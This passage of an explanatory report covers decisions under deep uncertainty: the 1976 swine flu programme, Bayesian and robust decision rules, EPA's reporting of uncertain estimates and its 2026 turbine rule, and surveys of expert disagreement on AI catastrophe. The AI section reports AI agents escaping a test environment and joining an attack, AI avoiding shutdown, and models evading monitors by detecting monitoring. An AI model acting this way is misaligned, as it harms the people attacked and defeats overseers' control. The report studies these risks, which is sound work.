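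Review dates alone might not have helped. Officials informally reconsidered the programme in 1976, after the first vaccine trials and again in July, and continued it both times. Without agreed criteria for stopping, people who have publicly committed to a programme can easily find a reason to continue it.

Officials also need an option to fall back on. Stoto (2002), in *The precautionary principle and emerging biological risks*, found that public health officials tend to take full action or none, rather than an intermediate step they can adapt. In 1976 the government could have made the swine flu vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared. But flu spreads quickly, so many people might have caught it before they could be vaccinated. Stockpiling would have been better only if officials could detect an outbreak and deliver the vaccine in time, which was also uncertain.

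### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that Sencer's memo implied a fairly high probability by calling a pandemic a "strong possibility," but left readers to guess how high. On this view, declining to state a probability only makes it harder to check.

The formal basis for the objection is a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage set out several conditions for consistent choice and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if they had a probability for every possible state of the world and picked the option with the best expected result. This holds even for someone with no information. In the sea-wall example, a consistent town that builds the high wall to minimize its expected cost acts as if the probability of a fast rise were at least 75%, even if it doesn't say so.

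Some rules for choosing without probabilities have the same effect as assigning them. Under one rule that Heal and Millner describe, the town takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best outcomes. If the worst outcome gets a weight of 40%, the average costs are $130 million for the low wall, $60 million for the high wall and $39 million for the raisable wall. These are the same as the expected costs for someone who thinks a fast rise has a 40% chance.

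The choice of scenarios can also hide judgments about probability. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as calling it impossible, while minimax regret counts every included scenario in full, however unlikely it is. Suppose an analyst adds a third scenario in which the sea rises so suddenly that the town has no time to raise its wall, and either low wall would leave the town with $300 million of damage. The raisable wall's greatest regret rises from $15 million to $255 million, and the high wall becomes the best choice under the rule. Yet someone who gives an ordinary fast rise a 20% chance should still prefer the raisable wall unless the chance of a sudden rise is above 11%. People who disagree about probabilities end up arguing about which scenarios to include, and the public may find that argument harder to follow.

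Defenders of robust methods can reply that a choice usually implies only a range of probabilities. Building the raisable wall commits the town to a probability between 2% and 75%, and people who could never agree on a single number may agree on that range. Savage's theorem also doesn't determine which probabilities to use. Experts who put a risk at 1 in 10 and at 1 in 1,000,000 can both be consistent, so the theorem gives little help to an agency that has to answer to both. Savage thought his theory suited only "small worlds", where people can think through all the consequences before they act.

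Another reply is to reject one of Savage's conditions. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people make but that no set of probabilities can explain. If one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, many people offered a prize for heads would rather bet on the fair coin. This suggests that they give the other coin less than a 50% chance of heads. Offered the same prize for tails, they still prefer the fair coin, which suggests that they also give the other coin less than a 50% chance of tails. But the two chances must add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%.

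This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. Some economists regard it as a mistake, a bias in judgment. Ellsberg did not, and later theorists, including Itzhak Gilboa, argued that it can be rational when information is poor. Some climate scientists also showed it in experiments modelled on Ellsberg's, where no single set of probabilities could represent their beliefs about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Heal and Millner think that reasonable people can disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational, and that policy analysis should allow for both views.

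An official can also use every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, a middle course between using one set and using none. Under the maxmin expected utility rule, the official works out each option's expected result under the set least favourable to it, then picks the option with the best of these results. If credible estimates of the chance of a fast rise run from 5% to 50%, the worst expected costs are $160 million for the low wall, $60 million for the high wall and $45 million for the raisable wall, so the raisable wall is best. If the estimates run up to 90%, the raisable wall's worst expected cost is $69 million and the high wall is best. One expert's extreme estimate can therefore determine the choice, just as one extreme scenario can. Other rules reduce this problem by giving less weight to less plausible estimates, but then someone has to choose the weights.

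The Bayesians are right that officials cannot choose without taking some position on what is likely. That is a reason to publish the position, which they can do without agreeing on a single probability. The town could announce that the raisable wall is the cheapest on average if the chance of a fast rise is between 2% and 75%, and invite anyone who thinks the chance is outside that range to explain why. The Institute of Medicine committee similarly suggested that using both expected values and robust methods may work in some cases.

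### When a choice cannot be undone

Adaptive management depends on being able to correct a mistake after discovering it. A sea wall that can be raised later is a good choice because there is usually some warning that the sea is rising, but a sudden rise would leave no time to raise the wall. Monitoring and review dates come too late if the first clear evidence of a hazard is the disaster itself.

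The risk of an irreversible disaster can also divide experts who had agreed on the raisable wall. Suppose a sudden rise would destroy the town behind either low wall, at a loss of $30 billion instead of $300 million. With a 20% chance of an ordinary fast rise, the raisable wall is the cheapest on average only if the chance of a sudden rise is below about 1 in 900. An expert who puts that chance at 1 in 10,000 would still build the raisable wall, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 would build the high wall. The choice now depends on which expert is right, and there may be very little evidence to settle that.

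The Institute of Medicine committee advised against relying on expected values when the consequences are irreversible or very costly to reverse. It suggested giving more weight to irreversible harms but did not say how much more. A Bayesian could object that a proper estimate of the loss already accounts for its permanence. But analysts often leave out the lost chance to learn and choose again, so the extra weight may correct a real error even if its exact size is hard to justify.

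Starting cautiously and relaxing later is often sensible. Heal and Millner describe a study by Woodward and Bishop (1997), who modelled climate policy under a catastrophic scenario and a milder one, and let governments change course in 2085. Under the maxmin rule, the best policy was to assume the catastrophe at first and ease off if the milder scenario turned out to be true. This works because a government can relax emissions limits later, although it cannot recover the money already spent on meeting them.

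The same approach fails if the precaution is also irreversible. A government can stop giving out a vaccine, but it can't take back the doses that people have already had. Waiting can also do permanent harm, because people may die in a pandemic before they are vaccinated. The committee acknowledged that in some cases no option does reasonably well across most of the plausible futures. Officials then have to decide which permanent mistake they would rather risk, and analyzing more scenarios won't settle that.

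## Reporting uncertain estimates without false precision

An official who has chosen which permanent mistake to risk still has to explain the choice, often to people who would rather have risked the other one. The explanation can fail if it gives numbers more exactly than the evidence allows, which is false precision, or if it lists so many doubts that readers can't tell which mattered.

### What a decision document should contain

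A decision document informs an agency's decision maker, or announces and explains the decision. The Institute of Medicine committee found that EPA's scientists identified uncertainties in extensive health assessments, but that the decision documents often lacked a thorough discussion of those uncertainties. Four recommendations in the final chapter of the National Academies' 2013 report address this gap.

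- Recommendation 1 covers the health assessment. The document should list the uncertainties, identify those that need attention and explain how they affect the decision. It should also state that uncertainty is inherent in science.
- Recommendation 3 covers any cost–benefit analysis. The committee wanted an explanation that general readers can follow, with links to a detailed one for specialists.
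- Recommendation 8.1 asks senior managers to be open about the basis for a decision, including how far uncertainty influenced it.
- Recommendation 8.2 asks for a discussion of which uncertainties research could reduce in the near term and which it could not.

The general statement about science is probably the least useful item, because EPA could use the same sentence in every document. Explaining how uncertainty affected the decision is harder, because officials have to work out whether a different answer to an open question would have led them to a different rule.

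The committee also wanted staff to warn officials if uncertainties were large enough to undermine a decision's credibility, while there was still time to change the schedule, goals or budget. The Institute of Medicine committee cited the Food and Drug Administration's decision on the diabetes drug Avandia as an example of explaining a disagreement well. Scientists disagreed about the evidence, but the public could still understand why the agency decided as it did.

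### One estimate in four forms

Suppose a factory's emissions expose a million people to a pollutant that may cause cancer. A filter would remove the pollutant for $150 million. If the agency counts each cancer as a loss of $10 million, the filter has to prevent more than 15 cases to be worth its cost. Analysts could report each person's lifetime risk in four forms.

| Form | What the agency reports | What a reader can do | What a reader can't do |
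|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 in 100,000 | Calculate that the filter would prevent 10 cases | Judge how far wrong the estimate may be |
| Range | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | See that the filter might prevent anything from 1 to 100 cases | Tell which part of the range is most likely |
| Distribution | A 5% chance that the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000, a 50% chance that it is below 1 in 100,000, and a 5% chance that it is above 1 in 10,000 | Calculate an average of about 27 cases, and a 39% chance that the filter is worth its cost | Check whether the model behind the distribution is right |
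| Separate results for rival models | About 27 cases if harm is proportional to dose, and none if there is a safe dose above what people breathe in | Work out how likely the first model has to be for the filter to be worth buying | Get one overall figure without weighting the models |

An official who saw only the point estimate would reject the filter, since 10 cases are worth $100 million. But 1 in 100,000 is only the median of the distribution. The average risk is about 2.7 in 100,000, because the highest possible values are so much larger than the rest. On average, therefore, the filter prevents $270 million of harm, even though there is a 61% chance that it prevents too little to justify its cost. (These figures assume a bell-shaped curve on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten.)

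A range is less misleading than a single number, but only if analysts explain what its ends mean. The ends could be the limits of a 90% interval, the lowest and highest estimates from a panel of experts, or the limits of what anyone thinks possible. A reader who assumes that every value in the range is equally likely will expect about 50 cases, nearly twice the average of the distribution.

The first three forms depend on harm being proportional to dose. With results for both models, an official can see that the filter is worth its cost only if that assumption has at least a 56% chance of being right ($150 million divided by $270 million). The agency could then write much of the document the committee wanted. It could state that scientists don't know whether the pollutant has a safe dose, that the agency requires the filter because it puts the chance of a safe dose below 44%, and that a five-year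 laboratory study might settle the question.

Rounding also matters, because if the agency reported 26.6 cases, readers might think its analysts could tell 26 from 27, when they can barely tell 1 from 100.

### Why an upper bound is not enough

When EPA estimates cancer risk from animal studies, it usually reports a cautious bound and leaves out the opposite bound and the rest of the distribution. The 2009 National Academies committee thought this approach reasonable but easy to misunderstand. Suppose a new study changes the range for the factory's pollutant to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 8,000. Scientists now know much more about the risk, because the ends of the range differ by a factor of 2.5 instead of 100. But anyone who sees only the upper bound will see it rise and may conclude that the risk has become more uncertain.

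Upper bounds are also a poor way to compare hazards. The factory's pollutant originally had an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and an average risk of 2.7 in 100,000. A better-studied pollutant might have an upper bound of 8 in 100,000 and an average risk of 5 in 100,000. An agency that ranked them by upper bound would deal with the factory's pollutant first, although the other would on average cause nearly twice as many cancers. The factory pollutant's upper bound is high partly because so little is known about it.

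The Institute of Medicine committee accepted that upper limits can indicate the best action where the law calls for more caution. Even then, officials and the public need a central estimate beside the limit to see how much caution the agency has applied.

The top of a range can mislead people about benefits as well. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it promised in a press release to prevent "up to 4,500 premature deaths" and bring "up to $46 billion in net health benefits" in 2032. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a defence of EPA's older methods from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, quotes the release. That passage gives the most that the standard might achieve, but not what EPA thought likely.

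### Words, numbers and graphs

Agencies often replace numbers with words such as "unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its terms fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and his colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended. Across languages, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

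An agency that uses words to describe risks should print the numbers beside them. Words are even less suitable for rare disasters. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it applies equally to risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Similarly, when a developer calls the risk from an AI model "very low", readers can't tell how low it is.

Graphs can show a whole distribution, but people may misread them. In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan tested nine kinds of graph on people with little technical training. When people looking at a probability curve were asked for the best estimate of a quantity, they tended to choose the curve's peak, which can be far from the average. On an ordinary scale, the curve for the factory's pollutant peaks at about 1.4 in 1,000,000, which implies one or two cancers instead of 27. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended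 marking the average clearly on the graph, which is an easy way to prevent this mistake.

### Stating uncertainty and keeping trust

The 2009 National Academies committee reported a strong sense among risk assessors that acknowledging uncertainty makes decisions more credible, though it said it knew of no research to prove this. Officials may worry that people will instead stop believing an agency that admits how little it knows.

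In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues presented 5,780 participants with facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the stated uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

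These results are reassuring, but trust did not rise, so they don't confirm what the risk assessors believed. The participants also had little at stake, unlike people living next to a factory whose owner disputes every estimate. In later experiments on nuclear power and Covid vaccines, John Kerr and colleagues found somewhat more support for candour. People trusted balanced messages about the evidence at least as much as persuasive ones, and those who were already sceptical trusted the balanced ones more.

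The effect of reporting uncertainty seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. In a 2020 review of experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reporting error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reporting disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects. An agency that reports rival models side by side may therefore lose some trust. Hiding the disagreement is still unwise, because opponents of the decision will probably reveal it.

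### EPA stops valuing cleaner air in dollars

An agency can also cite false precision as a reason to leave an estimate out. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule published on 15 January 2026, limits emissions of nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines. These gases help form fine particles and ozone. In the economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) said it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing either pollutant. It would still estimate the change in emissions, and might return to money values once it had enough confidence in its models.

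This affects far more than turbines. According to Resources for the Future, most of the estimated benefits of all federal regulations in recent decades have come from preventing deaths from fine particles and ozone.

EPA said that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", and gave several reasons:

- It had published single estimates, which suggested that it understood the benefits better than it did.
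- It had often used a national average benefit per ton of pollution, although a ton does more harm near a city than far from people, and weather and chemistry also vary by region.
- As the air gets cleaner, more of the benefit has to come from reductions at low concentrations, where the effects are less certain. EPA wanted to examine whether to treat exposures below its national air quality standards separately.

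These complaints have some merit. The 95% intervals in EPA's 2005 analysis of the Clean Air Interstate Rule left out major uncertainties, and a national average is a crude measure for a rule that raises costs for about three turbines a year. But the complaints support reporting a wider range, or several ranges, which EPA had the means to do. Resources for the Future points out that EPA's own software produces full distributions of health effects and their value. For deaths from fine particles, EPA had also reported separate estimates from two major studies, warned readers not to average them, and run an expert elicitation. In its guidance, the White House budget office asks agencies for probability distributions where possible, with upper and lower bounds to complement the central estimate.

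On low concentrations, the institute replies that an air quality standard is a policy judgment, and that air that meets it can still do harm. In 2024 EPA itself wrote that studies still supported a straight-line relationship between long-term exposure and deaths, with no threshold, though it was less sure of the curve's shape below 8 micrograms per cubic metre. Some recent studies suggest that each additional microgram does more harm at low concentrations than at high ones. The true benefit could therefore be larger or smaller than EPA's old estimates, and leaving the estimate blank is not a neutral way to report that uncertainty.

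EPA dropped the health figures because it doubted them, but it did not apply the same standard to costs. It estimated that the rule's stricter limits would cost $19.4 million through 2032, in present value at a 3% discount rate. It also estimated 30 years of fuel savings from large, efficient turbines, using a single gas price of $3.43 per million British thermal units. Subtracting the cost from these savings left a net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million, a range that reflects only whether firms build two or four of these turbines every five years. The section on cost uncertainty is one paragraph long. The Institute of Medicine committee had complained in 2013 that uncertainty about costs received much less attention than uncertainty about health.

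### What EPA could have reported instead

EPA could have published a break-even figure without settling on a value for health. The rule allows the efficient turbines to emit more nitrogen oxides than before. At a 3% discount rate and the lower rate of construction, each year's new turbines of this type save $10.4 million over 30 years, after their extra building cost, and add 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Discounted the same way, 30 years of these emissions come to about 920 tons, so the harm outweighs the saving if it exceeds about $11,000 per ton. Readers could have compared this figure with published estimates of the harm, however widely those vary.

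EPA's emissions table makes the comparison difficult because it stops in 2032, while the fuel savings run for decades. Over the years the table covers, the total change in emissions could be anywhere from a cut of 765 tons to an increase of 220 tons. The analysis shows that the rule saves money, but not whether it improves health.

### The dispute over the change

Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, told NPR that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one (KIOS, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). An EPA spokesperson denied that the agency was ignoring such benefits, telling ABC News (2026), "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact."

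Mondaq's legal commentary *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that the critics overstate the change. These cost–benefit analyses come from presidential orders, whereas the Clean Air Act directs EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of better health. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in comments reported by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), that EPA has to consider both costs and benefits, but the courts have not specified how.

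It is therefore hard to show that the missing figure weakened the turbine rule. The final rule does less than the 2024 proposal, whose health benefits EPA had valued at up to $670 million (E&E News, *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*). EPA had also projected that the proposal would cut nitrogen oxides by almost 2,700 tons in 2032 (E&E News, *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards*), while the final rule's projected cut for that year is between 15 and 296 tons. But EPA might have made the same changes with a full estimate of the benefits, though it would have had to publish the health benefits lost.

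On 16 March 2026 six groups, including the Sierra Club and the American Lung Association, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, NRDC objects that EPA counted the cost of controls to industry but not the savings from cleaner air. The oil and gas industry is also challenging the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). Four environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, have separately petitioned EPA to reconsider it.

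In June, in a separate case, the same court refused EPA's request to strike down the 2024 standard for fine particles, Shepardson and Volcovici report in *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants*. EPA had argued that its own failure to consider costs was unreasonable. The ruling keeps the standard in place but doesn't settle whether EPA has to value health benefits in dollars.

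### The executive order on "Gold Standard Science"

When EPA issued the turbine rule, it was already under an executive order to report uncertainty. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires federal employees to document the uncertainties in the scientific information behind a decision, including how uncertainty carries through any models. When they communicate results, they should give the degree of uncertainty and a model's main assumptions. They also have to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only where the law requires it or they are "otherwise pertinent".

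The duties to document and communicate uncertainty are close to what the Institute of Medicine committee wanted. But the order does not require an agency to explain how uncertainty changed a decision or which uncertainties research could soon reduce.

The rule on unlikely scenarios is more contentious. The order cites a fisheries agency that based its opinion on a worst-case projection for North Atlantic right whales, although the agency thought the projection "very likely" wrong. An appeals court overturned the opinion. This is a fair example of misusing a worst case. But under deep uncertainty nobody may be able to say how likely a scenario is, and the Institute of Medicine committee discouraged analysts from trying. An official who dislikes a scenario could cite the missing probability as a reason to drop it. Whether an assumption is "overly" precautionary also depends on which mistake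 the official would rather make, which is not a scientific question. The exception for "otherwise pertinent" scenarios is broad enough to permit almost any scenario, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who applies it.

Each agency head assigns a senior appointee to oversee the handling of alleged violations. In *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, Union of Concerned Scientists analyst Barbati-Dajches (2025) calls the order a smoke screen for a political agenda. In a statement titled *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, welcomes it as a "sea-change" in policy.

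The order's definition of scientific information includes engineering and the social sciences, so it seems to cover EPA's cost estimates as well as its health estimates. On a plain reading, EPA should have shown how uncertainty about gas prices affects the turbine rule's 30-year fuel savings. The groups suing over the rule can't enforce the order, because it creates no rights they can use against the government in court.

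## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe

A rule against relying on "highly unlikely" scenarios is easy to apply only where people roughly agree on what is likely, and they don't agree about AI. Some researchers expect companies to build AI systems far more capable than people, and fear that these systems could escape human control and wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the odds that well-known figures have given for an AI catastrophe. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the lowest, below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the highest, 99.9%.

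### What the numbers refer to

This gap exists partly because people are answering different questions. A probability of catastrophe means little without an outcome, a deadline and a condition, and people often leave one out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower if he thinks either is likely.

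Estimates of the risk can differ several-fold just because they cover different periods. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is a constant 1% a year should give about 10% for the next decade and about 53% for the next 75 years.

The outcomes that count as catastrophe differ even more. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asks about the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In a study by MIT researchers, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough. A large computer failure might cause such a loss without killing anyone.

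In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, described the median answer to an AI Impacts question as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Other experts give no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which readers could take to mean 1% or 40%.

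### The latest surveys

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, which it conducted in December 2024. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median estimate was 10% and the mean about 18%. The table shows the distribution alongside four other surveys, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

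| Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment (three wordings combined) | 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25% | Portfolio |
| A standing panel of experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
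| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | An AI catastrophe this century | More than 40% gave at least 10% | Alliancy |
| 50 Nordic researchers and other experts | Extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%, with some declining to estimate | Omni |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk | IDM |

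About half of the AI Impacts respondents gave answers below 10%, so the median of 10% does not represent a consensus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 5% in the October 2023 survey. Opinion probably shifted less than this doubling suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents switch between those answers.

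The low response rate is a bigger problem. The 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance were about 760 people, less than 4% of those invited, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. A self-selected group can have very different views from everyone else. When organisers put a similar question to the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). On the other hand, the AI Impacts researchers think their sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, some of whom give very high estimates.

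AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the group's 2023 results by pointing out that four differently worded questions gave similar medians. That makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the result, but it doesn't show how the people who didn't reply would have answered. Wording did matter elsewhere in the latest survey. Researchers gave 2042 when asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation.

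Researchers who give extinction a sizeable probability may still worry more about other things. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that researchers, in thousands of answers to open questions, mostly raised more immediate social concerns.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a further 241 answers to the AI Impacts question, all from language models, with a typical answer of 10%. The paper warns that the models are probably repeating published polls, so their answers add almost no evidence. People can repeat each other's numbers too, although that is harder to check.

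The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a better-defined question. Its members include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at leading AI companies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median risk estimate for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so disagreement about the speed of progress can't by itself explain estimates that differ a thousandfold. Panel members also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

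People can misread even a careful panel's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to reword an early result after readers objected that it had presented a forecast of panel members' later opinions as an ordinary probability, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, and some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other.

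*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a follow-up that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who had given less than 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, mainly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to give more than 10%. Because they chose people for their disagreement, the gap between the groups is not an estimate of how opinion in the field divides.

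The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays arguing that AI is dangerous. Both groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to try to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

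| Probability of existential catastrophe | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the two groups' medians shrank from 250 to about 170, but the debate may not explain all of the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' estimates differed from one another by a factor of 20,000, and the most worried sceptic's estimate ended up close to that of the least worried member of the concerned group.

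The participants and organisers also suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that settling this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates by only about 5%.

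Even a good crux might do little to move a sceptic who starts at 1%. For example, an event with a 20% chance of happening might raise this person's estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Either way, the estimate would still be far below 20%. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power. The near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, hardly divided the two groups.

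The groups agreed on more than their medians suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

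Rosenberg (2025) published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the peer-reviewed journal *Risk Analysis*. Some of what the sceptics asked to see demonstrated has since happened. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. This falls short of agents copying themselves and resisting shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the incident changed their views.

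### How moderate disagreements multiply

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether society would respond adequately, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. Together, these disagreements could produce a 170-fold gap without either side being wildly wrong about any one of them.

Suppose both groups give a 90% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100. Three more things must happen for a catastrophe: the AI develops dangerous goals, people fail to stop it, and it succeeds in destroying humanity. A concerned person who gives each step a 60% chance, given that the earlier ones happen, would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.9 × 0.6³, or about 19%. A sceptic who gives each step 11% would put it at 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 0.12%. These invented figures reproduce almost the whole gap between the groups, although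 the two people differ by less than a factor of six on any step.

Studying the steps separately therefore makes sense. *Why They Disagree* does this for arguments on a popular podcast, sorting them into disputes about definitions, facts, causes and morals. The National Academies' classes are similar.

| Kind of disagreement | Example for AI | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Variability | AI models and developers' safeguards differ | Nothing removes it, but testing each model describes it |
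| Parameter uncertainty | How often a monitor catches a specified dangerous behaviour | More tests |
| Model uncertainty | Whether AI research speeds itself up, and whether control methods keep working as systems improve | Experience with more capable systems, perhaps too late |
| Values | How much freedom or economic growth to give up for safety | Discussion, not research |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for concentrating on what can be measured. Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can estimate the probability that someone detects a specified dangerous behaviour in time to act, or that an intervention works after detection. These estimates have ordinary margins of error, but it is hard to use them to predict a system that doesn't exist yet. A monitor that catches 99% of today's models' attempts at dangerous behaviour may catch far fewer by a model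 that can detect monitoring, and repeating the test on today's models won't reveal this.

The dispute over whether AI can speed up its own development is partly about facts that people could check now. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% of the 103 researchers in the October 2026 survey thought AI could already do this with little human help. Another 35% thought this was between 3 and 25 years away. A clearer definition and some measurements might remove much of that disagreement, but they would not settle how far the process could go before it ran short of computing power or ideas.

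### Is the uncertainty deep?

The Institute of Medicine committee expected interviewing experts to help little when the parties disagree about causes, initial probabilities or how bad each outcome would be. Experts on AI catastrophe disagree about all three, though more about some than others.

One cause of the disagreement was that the two groups in the 2023 study had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. Experts in the earthquake dispute made progress despite having rival models, because they could give some weight to each. A sceptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% is doing something similar, but one who puts it at 0.0001% gives almost no weight to the concerned group's view.

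The initial probabilities differ enormously, and eight weeks of shared evidence barely changed them. The evidence so far is too weak to bring such different estimates together, as it was when two people judged storms from a 20-year record.

People agree most about how bad the outcome would be. One sceptic in the study called even a 1% risk high, and another participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying. They disagree more about what to give up to avoid it. LeCun, whom TVW quotes, regards centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, and some safety measures could increase that danger. Alliancy reports that in the October survey, almost 40% of researchers wanted slower development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

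It is reasonable to call the overall probability of AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, but not every question it depends on, because tests could settle some of them.

AI also differs from the chemicals that regulators usually assess because there are no data to extrapolate from, and because AI changes while experts study it, as a chemical like arsenic does not. An assessor can use tumour data from rats to extend a dose-response curve to people, but no data relate the capability of an AI system to the chance of extinction. The AI Impacts answers were about 21 months old when they were published, and the field had changed in the meantime.

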